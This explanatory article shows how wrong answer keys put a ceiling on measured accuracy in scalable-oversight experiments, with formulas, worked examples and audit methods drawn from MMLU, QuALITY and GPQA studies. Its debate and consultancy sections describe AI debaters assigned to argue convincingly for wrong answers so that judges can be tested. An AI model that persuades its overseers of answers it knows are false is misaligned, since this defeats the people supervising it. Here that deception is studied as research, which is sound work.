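# Accuracy ceilings from wrong answer keys in AI oversight experiments

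## How an answer key scores an oversight experiment

An oversight experiment tests whether people, or weaker AI systems, can tell right from wrong in the work of a more capable AI system. Researchers give these overseers a set of questions and some way to draw on the more capable system's knowledge. The overseers' score is the share of their final answers that match the answer key, the list of answers that the experiment counts as correct.

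Suppose the set holds 100 questions and the key gives the wrong answer for 8 of them, which are called miskeyed items. An overseer who answers all 100 correctly agrees with the key on only 92, so the experiment records 92%. More practice or better assistance will not raise that figure. In the simplest case, this ceiling is one minus the share of miskeyed items. Someone who reads the result without knowing about the miskeyed items will probably attribute the missing 8 points to the overseer.

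Eight bad entries hardly matter while overseers score around 60%, but as scores approach 90%, wrong keys may account for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

### Sandwiching and the stored key

The wider problem behind these experiments is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Developers steer today's systems largely with human judgements of their outputs, and those judgements lose their value when people can no longer tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues noted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that the problem is awkward to study in advance, because the systems of that time did not broadly exceed human abilities.

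They get around this with a design based on sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters choose a task on which a model already does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts understand the task and honestly try to do it well, but they lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as asked. The experts have the knowledge and try in good faith to apply it.

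Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed a lot of medical research, but also a lot of debunked research and uninformed chatter. The experiment tests whether non-clinicians can get it to give only appropriate advice without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. They try different methods until they are convinced they have succeeded. Clinicians then review the model's behavior and compare it with that of a model they supervised themselves. If the non-experts turn out to have been fooled, the researchers revise the method and repeat the cycle.

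The experts in this design take no part in the oversight. Bowman and colleagues write that the experts' role is "only to serve as a reference", and they treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision the model can receive. The measurement therefore depends on the experts being right.

Bowman and colleagues ran their first experiment without live experts, a relaxation they call "labels in place of experts". Researchers pick a task, such as multiple-choice question answering, that already has a test with an answer key, and use the score on that test in place of the experts' verdict. Bowman and colleagues used two such tests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY has questions about stories and articles of roughly 5,000 words. They acknowledge that without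 experts it is harder to measure the best performance an expert could have drawn out of the model, and so harder to say how satisfactory a given solution is. They still regard progress in the simpler setting as progress on the general problem, which seems fair for a first attempt.

The swap has another drawback, which they do not list. A clinician who reviews an answer about a dose can object that the question leaves out the patient's weight, or can concede that the non-experts were right and the textbook is out of date. The compilers of a stored key made each judgement once, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose, and the experiment applies it to every overseer without further review.

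Bowman and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. To their knowledge, they were the first to try giving MMLU questions to human participants, and their pilot runs revealed recurring formatting errors. MMLU's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones, and the experiment used the corrected version of 30 August 2022. Wrong letters in an answer key are harder to notice than formatting errors because they look just like right ones.

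Later work has taken this shortcut further. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe their setting as a simplified form of sandwiching that replaces the experts with fixed labels. They also replace the non-expert humans with weaker language models. This makes large experiments cheap, but it leaves no human participant who might notice an odd question and complain.

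### Debate and consultancy

Much of the evidence on oversight comes from two set-ups, debate and consultancy, in which the overseer is called the judge. In debate, two informed parties argue for opposing answers, and the judge, who knows less than either, picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, so that an opponent who knows the facts keeps each debater honest. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one informed party, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of current training practice, in which a human rates the answers of a system that may only sound truthful.

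Both set-ups start from an ordinary multiple-choice question. The researchers keep only the option that the key marks as correct and one other. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, two human debaters who can read the whole story defend one option each to a judge who has never read it. The stories are science fiction, which prevents the judge from relying on general knowledge. On each turn a debater may write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotations, which the judge sees highlighted as genuine. A consultant gets double those limits to keep the amount of argument per round equal. The judge states a probability for each option after every round and decides when to stop.

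Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. They ran every consultancy twice, once for each option, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In these two studies, the judge lacks the source text. Kenton and colleagues included such tasks and added others in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model.

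The answer key affects a debate experiment well before scoring, because it determines which option is kept as the correct answer and therefore which debater the researchers call honest. If the key is wrong and the other option is correct, the researchers record the debater who reports the story accurately as dishonest. They then count any judge whom that debater convinces as deceived.

It can shape the judge's incentives too. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the formula

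S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the marked answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leave the small charge for length aside and take a judge who is 99% sure of the right answer. If the key agrees, the judge loses about 0.01 of a point. If the key has the other option marked, p is 0.01 and the loss is about 6.6 points, whereas a judge who had shrugged and stayed at 50% would have lost exactly 1. On a miskeyed item the heaviest penalty falls on the judge who is both right and confident.

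Michael and colleagues dealt with this difficulty openly. They asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and they told all participants how the questions had been created. When a question is faulty, the debate becomes an argument about what the writer had in mind. This rule is sensible for a research game, but it means that matching the key is no longer quite the same as giving a true answer, since a shrewd judge can agree with a key that is wrong.

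### Four ways for a key to fail

The simplest fault in an answer key is that it marks the wrong option as correct. For example, a question might ask at what temperature water boils at sea level, with the options 100 °C and 90 °C, and a copying error might mark 90 °C as correct. An overseer who knows the answer and gives it is then marked wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had annotators re-examine a large sample of MMLU by hand and found errors of this kind. For one question, the original source gives B as the answer, but MMLU has C. In other cases the label disagreed with the source and they could not find out why.

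A question may also have two defensible answers. Suppose a question asks which medicine brings down a fever, the options are paracetamol and ibuprofen, and the key lists only paracetamol. A doctor has no medical reason to prefer either and will match the key about half the time. Gema and colleagues describe a logic question in MMLU whose key marks one formula correct and the same formula with fewer brackets wrong. Missing context can also make a second answer defensible. MMLU's law questions are based on United States law but don't always state this, so a lawyer trained elsewhere could defend a different option.

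Some questions have no correct option. If a question asks how many moons Mars has and offers only "one" and "three", knowing that there are two doesn't help. According to Gema and colleagues, this can happen when compilers cut a question from five options to four and remove the correct one. Michael and colleagues give an example from their debates. The question asked for the specialities of the Red and Green Doctors in a story called "Rx". The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", and the answer key marked "Unknown" as correct. One debater opened by telling the judge that neither option was correct, quoted the passage that gives the specialities as medicine and surgery, and then argued about what the question writer must have thought.

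The last fault is a question that rests on a false premise. For example, a lighthouse keeper in a story loses a letter, and the question asks whether he burned it to protect his sister or to spite the captain. A reader who knows the story perfectly would refuse to answer, because the keeper never burned the letter, but a two-option format doesn't allow a refusal.

Researchers classify these faults differently. Michael and colleagues group false premises and plainly wrong answers under one heading, "Bad Question". Gema and colleagues had annotators judge whether the question and options were clear before judging whether the marked answer was right, so unclear questions form a separate class. Two auditors could therefore agree about every question in a test and still report different numbers of errors.

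Cutting the options down to two also changes how often a fault in the answer key affects the result. Suppose one of the three unmarked options is a second defensible answer. Kenton and colleagues generally chose the wrong option at random, which keeps that answer a third of the time. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept the "best distractor", the wrong option that earlier annotators had found most tempting, and a second defensible answer is a strong candidate for that. When the key marks a wrong option as correct, the cut may remove the true answer and leave a question with no right option.

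Careful compilers screen for these problems. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had three or five annotators read each passage in full and answer its questions with no time limit. The keyed answer is the majority choice among those annotators and the question's writer, and it differs from the writer's choice on about 4% of the questions collected. Pang and colleagues dropped any question without a majority answer, and any that most annotators called ambiguous or unanswerable. But annotators approved a question by ticking a box that said a single choice was "the most correct", and they could honestly tick it when every option was wrong and one was closest to right.

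### What an expert baseline measures

Charts of oversight results often have a line near the top with a label such as "expert accuracy". This line usually shows how often the experts agreed with the same answer key, though it is natural to read it as the accuracy that full knowledge would reach.

To measure human accuracy on QuALITY, Pang and colleagues had three new annotators answer each of 367 questions about 20 passages, and compared the majority answer with the key. The two agreed on 93.5% of the questions, the figure Bowman and colleagues list for QuALITY as "Expert Human (published estimates)". The remaining 6.5% includes both questions the annotators got wrong and questions on which the key was wrong, and the figure doesn't show how many there were of each. The key's error rate could also be higher than 6.5%, because if the new annotators misread a passage in the same way as the people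 whose votes made the key, their shared mistake counts as a correct answer.

In the 100-question example, an expert who never errs would score 92%, which the chart would show as a line. An overseer who also scored 92% would appear to have reached expert level, and the comparison would be fair here because the same 8 wrong entries in the key count against both. But readers could not infer from the chart that experts get 8% of such questions wrong.

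The comparison is weaker when the expert baseline comes from a different set of questions. Khan and colleagues did not measure an expert baseline for human judges. They used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues report for the harder half of QuALITY. They expected the true expert level on their own selection to be higher, because they had kept only questions on which every untimed annotator agreed with the key. For language-model judges, they measured a baseline by giving a model the full text, as Kenton and colleagues also did. Both teams scored those models against the stored key.

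The expert line for MMLU in the table of Bowman and colleagues is 90%, which they describe as a hypothesised performance for a committee of experts. They knew of no human scores on MMLU other than their own. No one compared experts' answers with the key to obtain this figure, so the key's errors do not affect it. It can therefore be higher than the best score that an overseer who is always right could get.

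## What a perfect overseer scores when some keys are wrong

An overseer matches the key when it gives the right answer to a correctly keyed question or the wrong answer that the key lists for a miskeyed one. Its score is the total of these two kinds of match.

In the earlier set of 100 questions with 8 miskeyed items, an overseer that correctly answers 95% of the 92 correctly keyed questions earns 87.4 points from them on average. If it also gives the wrong keyed answer on a quarter of the miskeyed items, it earns 2 more points, and its observed score is 89.4%.

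The general formula puts letters in place of these numbers:

- e, the key error rate, is the share of items in the set that are miskeyed.
- g, clean accuracy, is the overseer's accuracy on correctly keyed items only.
- m, the match rate on miskeyed items, is how often the overseer gives the wrong keyed answer when the key is wrong.
- s is the observed score.

Correctly keyed items make up a share 1 − e of the set and produce matches at rate g. Miskeyed items make up a share e and produce matches at rate m. Adding the two gives

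s = (1 − e)g + em

An overseer who is always right has g = 1. They never give a wrong answer, so m = 0, and the formula becomes

s = (1 − e) × 1 + e × 0 = 1 − e

With 8% of items miskeyed, that is 92%.

The formula holds for people and AI systems, and for any number of options. It also holds whether or not the overseer tends to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, because m already includes any such tendency. Using the formula requires a value for e, which researchers usually have to estimate, for instance by having experts recheck a sample of items.

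### Why the ceiling is not a maximum

A perfect overseer scores 1 − e, but an imperfect one can score higher, even though 1 − e is called a "ceiling". The formula reaches its maximum of 1 when g and m are both 1. For example, an overseer who answers the 92 good questions correctly and gives the wrong keyed answer to the 8 bad ones scores 100% despite being wrong 8 times.

Under some conditions, the highest score an overseer can expect is 1 − e. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved this for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the input's true class, and that within each class the right label is more common than any single wrong one. Under these assumptions, a classifier that is always right has the highest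 expected score, which is 1 − e.

If nothing about a question indicates that its key is wrong, the right answer is the one most likely to match the key. An overseer who gives a different answer may gain a point on the occasional miskeyed question but loses one on correctly keyed questions, which are far more common.

Occasional typing slips produce roughly random errors in an answer key, but a question writer who believes a popular myth produces errors that an overseer can share. For example, if a question asks what share of the brain people use and the key marks "10%", anyone who believes the myth will match the key.

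The theorem also concerns the expected score over an endless supply of fresh labels, and results on a short list can differ. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight data points in two classes, where each label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. With eight labelled samples, a classifier can match every label, but it is then right only 75% of the time. With 32 samples, the same point appears with conflicting labels, so a classifier can match at most 75% of the labels, and the one that does is right about every point. An oversight experiment has only one keyed answer per question, so its key never contains a conflict that would expose an error.

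Researchers who publish a ceiling should therefore word it carefully, as Santhoshkumar (2026) does in *TamilEOT*, a paper on models that detect whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. The labels were right on an estimated 99.3% of test clips where two sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% where they disagreed, or 97.1% overall when weighted by each group's share of the test set. Santhoshkumar notes that accuracy much above this level would mean agreeing with the labeller's errors, but treats the figure as an estimate rather than a hard ceiling because it comes from 197 clips that one person listened to.

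### Different overseers with the same score

The formula contains two unknown facts about the overseer, g and m, and a single score cannot settle both. Take a set with e = 0.10 and an observed score of 0.90. A perfect overseer gets this score. So does an overseer with g = 0.933 and m = 0.6:

0.90 × 0.933 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.84 + 0.06 = 0.90

In a set of 100 questions, the imperfect overseer answers 84 of the 90 correctly keyed questions correctly. On the 10 miskeyed questions, they give the key's wrong answer 6 times, so they get at most 4 right. Their true accuracy, t, the share of all questions they actually get right, is therefore at most 88%, compared with 100% for the perfect overseer.

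These two are part of a longer list. All the overseers below score 0.90 when e = 0.10.

| Match rate on miskeyed items (m) | Clean accuracy (g) | Highest possible true accuracy (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.967 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.933 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.80 |

The observed score and the true accuracy can differ by as much as e in either direction. On a correctly keyed question, an answer matches the key only if it is right, so any difference comes from the miskeyed items. In this example, a score of 90% is compatible with any true accuracy from 80% to 100%.

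### Faulty questions with two options

Most debate and consultancy experiments give the judge only two options, and how much a faulty question lowers a perfect judge's score depends on which two they are.

If the answer key marks the right option wrong and the wrong option right, a perfect judge picks the option that is actually right and scores zero on that question.

If neither option is right, or both are equally defensible, a perfect judge has no reason to prefer the keyed one. The judge will match the key about half the time, and so lose half a point per item on average. The same is true of a question with a false premise, since it has no true answer.

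Write a for the share of items with swapped marks and b for the share with no single right answer. The ceiling is then

1 − a − b/2

Suppose that 5 of 100 questions have swapped marks and 6 have no single right answer. A perfect judge loses 5 points on the swapped questions and about 3 on the other 6, so it scores about 92%. A set of 100 with 8 swapped questions and no other faults has the same ceiling, despite having 3 fewer faulty questions. The ceiling therefore can't be calculated from an audit that reports only the number of faulty questions.

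The half point is an average, so luck also affects a perfect judge's score. With 6 such questions in the set, this judge could match the key on all of them and score 95%, or on none and score 89%.

Michael and colleagues used the half-point rule to estimate an upper bound for the judges in their debates. After each debate, they asked the debaters to rate whether the marked answer was correct, from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct), with 3 meaning totally ambiguous. Debaters gave a 3 on 10% of questions, a 2 on 1% and a 1 on 2%. Counting each 3 as a 50% chance of a correct answer, they calculated an upper bound of about 92.5%. (The rounded percentages give 92% if each 2 and 1 counts as a wrong key, and rounding can account for the difference.) Most of the loss, about 5 points, comes from questions the debaters found ambiguous rather than from plainly wrong keys.

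Judges of human debates reached 84% accuracy, 8.5 points below the bound of 92.5%. Michael and colleagues caution that the real bound may be higher, because debaters may have been able to guess the intended answer even when they thought it was wrong. The two best judges judged 36 debates between them and matched the key in every one. If the bound were exactly 92.5%, two perfect judges would do this about 6% of the time, so luck is one possible explanation.

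### Judges who also make mistakes

The formula becomes simpler if the only faults in a two-option set are swapped marks and the judge's errors are independent of the key's. Independence here means that the judge is right equally often, at rate t, on good and miskeyed items. On a good item, a match takes a right answer, so g = t. On a miskeyed item with only two options, every wrong answer is the keyed answer, so m = 1 − t. Putting both into the general formula gives

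s = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

The table shows the result for e = 0.08.

| True accuracy (t) | From right answers, t(1 − e) | From wrong answers, (1 − t)e | Observed score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.836 |
| 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.004 | 0.878 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 0 | 0.920 |

When 8% of the keys are wrong (e = 0.08), a judge who is right 95% of the time scores just under 88%. Only about 5 of the 12 missing points come from the judge's own mistakes. Wrong keys also shrink the gaps between protocols to 1 − 2e times their true size, so a true 5-point lead for debate over consultancy appears as 4.2 points.

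The same arithmetic applies in other fields that score a classifier against imperfect labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* includes an example with 1,000 cases, a classifier that is right 80% of the time, and reference labels that are wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the classifier agrees with the reference on 740 cases, 720 where both are right and 20 where both are wrong. The formula gives the same figure, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

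*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* assumes independence when comparing a new medical test with an imperfect reference test, and calls the assumption reasonable if, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms. A blood test and a scan might meet that condition, but a judge and a question writer are less likely to, because both are readers who can be misled by the same sentence.

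The independence assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a judge answers 100 two-option questions, 8 of them miskeyed, and is actually wrong on exactly 5, for a true accuracy of 95%. If all 5 mistakes fall on correctly keyed questions, the judge matches the key on 87 questions and scores 87%. If all 5 fall on miskeyed questions, the judge matches the key on those 5 and on all 92 correctly keyed questions, and scores 97%. The formula gives 87.8%, near the bottom of this range, because under independence most of the judge's mistakes fall on the correctly keyed questions, which are far more numerous.

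At t = 1, the figure is 92% with or without the assumption, because a perfect judge makes no mistakes that could coincide with the key's.

### Four options

Bowman and colleagues kept all four options in their sandwiching experiment, so a wrong answer on a miskeyed item did not automatically match the key. Suppose the right answer is among the four and the key marks one of the other three. An overseer who errs can land on any of those three. If their errors spread evenly, one in three matches the key, so m = (1 − t)/3. With independent errors, the score is

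s = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e/3

For e = 0.08, an overseer with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.831, compared with 0.836 in the two-option case. An overseer with a true accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.875, and a perfect overseer again scores 0.92. Spreading the overseer's errors evenly across the wrong options is a simplification, since a wrong answer that misled the question writer will probably mislead overseers too. If every error landed on the keyed option, the two-option formula would apply again. In these examples, the two formulas differ by at most about half a percentage point.

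The formula gives the expected results at extreme values. An overseer who guesses at random has t = 0.25 and scores 0.25 whatever the error rate. If three quarters of the keys are wrong, with the errors spread evenly, the key is no better than a random draw from the four options, and every overseer scores 0.25. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) contains a matching result for trained classifiers. With c classes and evenly spread errors, the lowest accuracy against the noisy labels is 1/c, at an error rate of (c − 1)/c.

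The number of options also affects how many points some faults take away. The table shows a perfect overseer's expected score on one faulty item, assuming they choose at random when they have no reason to prefer an option.

| Fault | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| The key marks a wrong option and the right one is available | 0 | 0 |
| No option is right | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two options are equally defensible and the key marks one | 1/2 | 1/2 |

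When researchers cut a four-option set down to two, they can therefore move the ceiling without changing a single key. Suppose the key marks a wrong option on 8% of the questions, with the right answer always among the other three. A perfect overseer scores 92% on the full set. Now the researchers keep the keyed option and one other, chosen at random. The right answer survives a third of the time, and the item then costs a full point as before. The rest of the time, neither remaining option is right, and the item costs half a point. The average cost is

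1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

and the ceiling rises to 1 − 0.08 × 2/3, or 94.7%. Researchers who keep the most tempting option may get no such rise. If that option turns out to be the right answer every time, the ceiling stays at 92%.

### The ceiling of a small sample

Strictly, e is the error rate of the questions the experiment uses. Researchers are more likely to know the error rate of the larger pool those questions were drawn from, and a small sample can easily have a higher or lower share of wrong keys than the pool.

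The main human experiment of Khan and colleagues used 47 questions. Purely as an illustration, suppose that 8% of the questions in a large pool have swapped marks and that researchers draw 47 of them at random. The expected number of miskeyed items is 47 × 0.08, or about 3.8. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical draw strays from that number, is

√(47 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 1.9

A random draw of 47 questions could easily contain anywhere from zero to seven miskeyed items, and about 97% of draws do. A perfect judge scores 100% if there are none and 85% if there are seven, because it then matches the key on only 40 questions. Two teams could draw questions from the same pool, run the same protocol with perfect judges, and report scores 10 points apart.

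Drawing from a small pool narrows the range a little. Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions for all their human experiments. If exactly 16 of those were miskeyed, the number of miskeyed questions in a random draw of 47 would have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1.9.

Collecting more judgements on the same questions doesn't raise this ceiling. Khan and colleagues gathered 953 judgements in this experiment, with four to eight for each question under each protocol. If the answer key had the right and wrong answers swapped on 4 of the 47 questions, perfect judges would always be marked wrong on those 4. They would score 43 out of 47, or 91.5%, whether each question received one judgement or a hundred.

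Error bars will be too narrow if they treat the 953 judgements as independent. For perfect judges and an 8% error rate in the answer keys, that assumption gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The ceiling actually varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 4 points, because only the 47 questions count as separate draws.

Extra judgements reduce the judges' own errors. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. On 47 questions, those figures would fit accurate votes and one or two wrong keys, so the actual sample may have had a smaller share of wrong keys than the 8% in the illustration. They would also fit a larger number of wrong keys that the combined votes happened to agree with.

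Khan and colleagues used the same 47 questions for every protocol, so debate and consultancy had the same ceiling. In the experiment of Bowman and colleagues, each participant answered all 100 questions in a condition, so hiring more participants would not have added questions. But people answered one sample of 100 questions alone and a different sample of 100 with the model's help. At a pool error rate of 8%, the ceilings of two such samples would typically differ by a few points (the standard deviation of the difference is 3.8 points). A difference of that size is too small to explain the main result on MMLU, where average individual accuracy rose from 57% without the model to 75% with it, but it could create or hide a difference of 3 points.

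A sample's ceiling becomes more predictable only with more questions. At a pool error rate of 8%, the ceiling usually lies between 87% and 97% for 100 questions, and between 89% and 95% for the 400 that Khan and colleagues used in their larger tests with language-model judges. Chen and colleagues give a more cautious bound for any fixed classifier, whatever the error rate. With 99% probability, a classifier's score on 1,000 randomly drawn items is at most 4.8 points above its long-run score against the same kind of imperfect labels. For 47 items, the limit is 22 points.

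## How to estimate the share of wrong keys

Experimenters can estimate e, the key error rate, in several ways. The one that takes the least work is to reuse figures published with the question set. The one that takes the most is to have specialists examine in detail every question that overseers keep getting wrong. Most of these methods count a proxy for miskeyed items, such as disagreements between experts, and experimenters can usually tell whether the count will be too high or too low.

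### Agreement among experts

People who compile hard question sets often ask a second expert to answer each question and then publish how often that expert matched the key. The share of mismatches is a first guess at e.

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein, who led the work on it, explained in a post for NYU how his team checked it. Experts tried to answer each other's questions within their own field, and they matched the key on 65% of the full collection. On that figure alone, up to 35% of the questions could contain a mistake. The team then read all the experts' responses. In 25% of the mismatches, the expert said or described how they had made a mistake themselves. Moving those cases to the other side gives

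0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.7375

or about 74%, which leaves up to 26% of questions in doubt. Rein suggests treating 74% as the ceiling for the full collection and not reading much into differences between models that score above it.

The 26% figure is probably too high an estimate of wrong keys. Experts admitted only the mistakes they noticed, and others will have made mistakes without noticing. Rein points out that two specialists in the same subfield can know different things, so a chemist may wrongly answer a sound question that lies just outside their own work. The estimate counts all these errors as wrong keys.

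As with the QuALITY baseline, experts can agree with a wrong key, either because they share the writer's misconception or because they happen to guess the marked option. These matches make the estimate of e too low.

An expert who checks a question set is simply another overseer, so the general formula applies to them too. If A is the agreement rate, then A = (1 − e)g + em, and solving for e gives

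e = (g − A)/(g − m)

The table shows what an agreement rate of 74% would imply under different assumptions about the experts. Blind guessing among four options would produce a match rate of 0.25 on miskeyed items.

| Experts' clean accuracy (g) | Match rate on miskeyed items (m) | Implied key error rate (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 26% |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 18% |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 25% |
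| 0.80 | 0 | 8% |

The same agreement rate therefore fits key error rates of 8% and 35% equally well. Rein's interpretation, that up to 26% of questions contain mistakes, corresponds to the first row. That 26% is an upper limit only if experts seldom match a wrong key.

Rein also describes a question that shows a fault can leave the score unaffected. It concerned Kraus operators, which represent how a process such as noise changes a quantum system. The question wrongly attributed them to a state rather than a process and misstated one of the quantities. One expert noticed the wording. Another answered wrongly, conceded a careless mistake and praised the question. A physicist later told Rein that the marked answer was still recognisably right, because the general properties of such operators ruled out the others. The question belongs in a count of faulty questions, but it would not lower a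 perfect overseer's score.

Compilers sometimes keep only the questions on which experts agreed with the key. GPQA's "diamond" set, the part researchers mainly use, requires that both experts matched the key, or that one matched it and the other made a clear mistake. This removes disagreements but not false agreement, where an expert matches the key for a wrong reason. Rein puts the share of sound questions in the diamond set somewhere between 74% and 100%. He guesses that false agreement is rare but calls this an intuition. The only way he can think of to measure it is to have the writer and the experts talk through each question.

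Hurried reviewers are more likely to let mistakes through. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions for language models, and its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each. FutureHouse, a research organisation, later used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% were incorrect or misleading.

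New checks of this kind are expensive. GPQA's experts earned almost $100 an hour and took roughly 15 minutes per question, so two checks cost about $50 per question. But a researcher who adopts an existing set gets the agreement rate for free, and it is a good first indicator. Agreement of 99% makes a serious problem with the key unlikely, unless the experts and the writers share misconceptions, while 74% leaves the share of wrong keys very uncertain and is a reason to pay for a better estimate.

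### Ratings by informed participants

In a debate experiment over a story, the debaters know the questions unusually well because they have read the whole text, searched it for evidence and seen the best case for both options. Researchers can ask them whether the marked answer is right by adding one line to a feedback form.

Michael and colleagues based their ceiling of about 92.5% on such ratings. They needed a figure of their own because, like Khan and colleagues, they had kept only questions on which every untimed annotator matched the key, so the published 89% was probably too low. With half a point off for each question rated 3 (totally ambiguous) and a full point for each one rated lower, the rounded shares give

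1 − 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.92

Shares that round to these figures can produce any ceiling from about 91% to 93%.

How the ambiguous questions are treated has a larger effect. If judges could always tell which answer the question writer intended, they would lose no points on the questions rated 3, and the ceiling would be 97%. If the better-supported option were always the unmarked one, they would lose a full point on each, and the ceiling would be 87%. Giving each a half point is a reasonable default when nobody knows how often the better-supported option is the marked one.

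The participants gave their ratings after the researchers had revealed the marked answer, so a debater with a mild doubt might have deferred to it. The debate itself may also have swayed the ratings, since one debater had just spent several rounds defending that answer and the other had been attacking it. Researchers could reduce both effects by having debaters write down their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before being assigned a side.

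Michael and colleagues also sorted the wrongly judged debates by cause. They tagged 13% of those debates as having a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer. Since judges got about 16% of debates wrong, that is about 2% of all debates. As a rough comparison, debaters rated 3% of answers as incorrect. The two figures may differ because the error analysis excludes debates in which the judge agreed with a wrong key, but they suggest that plainly wrong keys were uncommon in this set.

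Ratings cover the questions that the experiment used, so researchers don't have to estimate one set's error rate from another's. Questions that came up in several debates counted several times, but they did in the judges' score too. The method works wherever some participants can see the evidence. It doesn't help much where the overseer and the assistant are equally unsure of the answer, or where the debaters are language models that researchers don't trust to criticise the key.

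### A random key audit

A key audit is a fresh expert check of whether the keyed answers are right. In the simplest form, researchers draw questions at random, give them to subject experts, and count the wrong keys. This is the most direct way to measure e, and its margin of error is easy to calculate.

Suppose auditors check 200 randomly drawn questions and find 14 wrong keys. The estimate of e is 14/200, or 7%. A different draw of 200 would probably have produced a slightly different count. One common formula for the range of plausible values, Wilson's interval, is

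(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found, n is the number checked and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.07 and n = 200, it runs from about 4% to 11%. If every wrong key costs a perfect overseer one point, the ceiling lies somewhere between 89% and 96%. An overseer who scores 90% on these questions might therefore be level with a perfect one or several points behind.

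Halving the width of this range requires checking about four times as many questions, so 56 wrong keys in 800 would give an interval from about 5.4% to 9%.

The calculation treats the 200 questions as a small part of a very large pool. When they make up a large share of the set, the uncertainty shrinks, because only the unchecked questions remain unknown. If the experiment used 400 questions and auditors checked a random half, the margin around 7% would fall to about 2.5 points either way. If auditors check every question, there is no sampling error. Many oversight experiments are small enough to check in full. The main human experiment of Khan and colleagues had 47 questions, less than a quarter of the 200 checked in the example above.

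Auditors also make mistakes, which matter most when few keys are wrong. Suppose they catch 80% of wrong keys but also reject 2% of right ones. If 14 of 200 keys are wrong, they will report about 15, because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel. If only 2 of the 200 are wrong, they will report between 5 and 6, about 4 of them false alarms. An audit that finds a low error rate may therefore still overstate it, in this example nearly threefold. Getting a second opinion on each reported error takes little work in that case, because there are so few.

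Hiding the key until the auditor has chosen an answer also helps, because a reader who sees the marked option first will tend to look for reasons it might be right. Auditors should then record the type of fault they found, because how much accuracy a perfect overseer loses depends on whether the right answer is among the options.

### Audits that sample each group separately

Wrong keys tend to cluster, for example in a textbook chapter whose answers were lost in conversion or in a subject whose compiler was careless. A stratified audit samples each group, such as a chapter or subject, separately and weights its error rate by its share of the whole set.

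The re-annotation of MMLU by Gema and colleagues is the largest audit of a test used in oversight research. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They tried to find each question in its original source, compared the source's answer with MMLU's, and then decided for themselves whether to accept it. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in places such as textbooks and government websites. After weighting the results by subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the full test are faulty.

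The share of faulty questions varies widely between subjects. Virology had 57 faulty questions out of 100, logical fallacies had 26 and college chemistry had 25. Nine subjects, including philosophy, prehistory and college physics, had none. Philosophy contains 311 questions, so a clean sample of 100 doesn't prove that all of them are sound. If 7 were faulty, a random sample of 100 would miss all 7 about 6% of the time. An experiment that uses only virology questions therefore has a much lower accuracy ceiling than one that uses only philosophy questions, and the overall figure of 6.49% doesn't fit either experiment.

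Weighting matters because the subjects differ greatly in size. Virology's rate of 57% applies to only 166 questions, so it adds about 0.7 points to the overall rate. Professional law has a rate of 18%, but it adds about 2 points because it contains 1,534 of the 14,042 questions. The unweighted share of faulty questions among the 5,700 checked is 5.9%. The weighted estimate has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. About two thirds of its variance comes from law, where 100 checked questions represent all 1,534. For estimating the overall rate, it would have been better to check more law questions and fewer from the small subjects.

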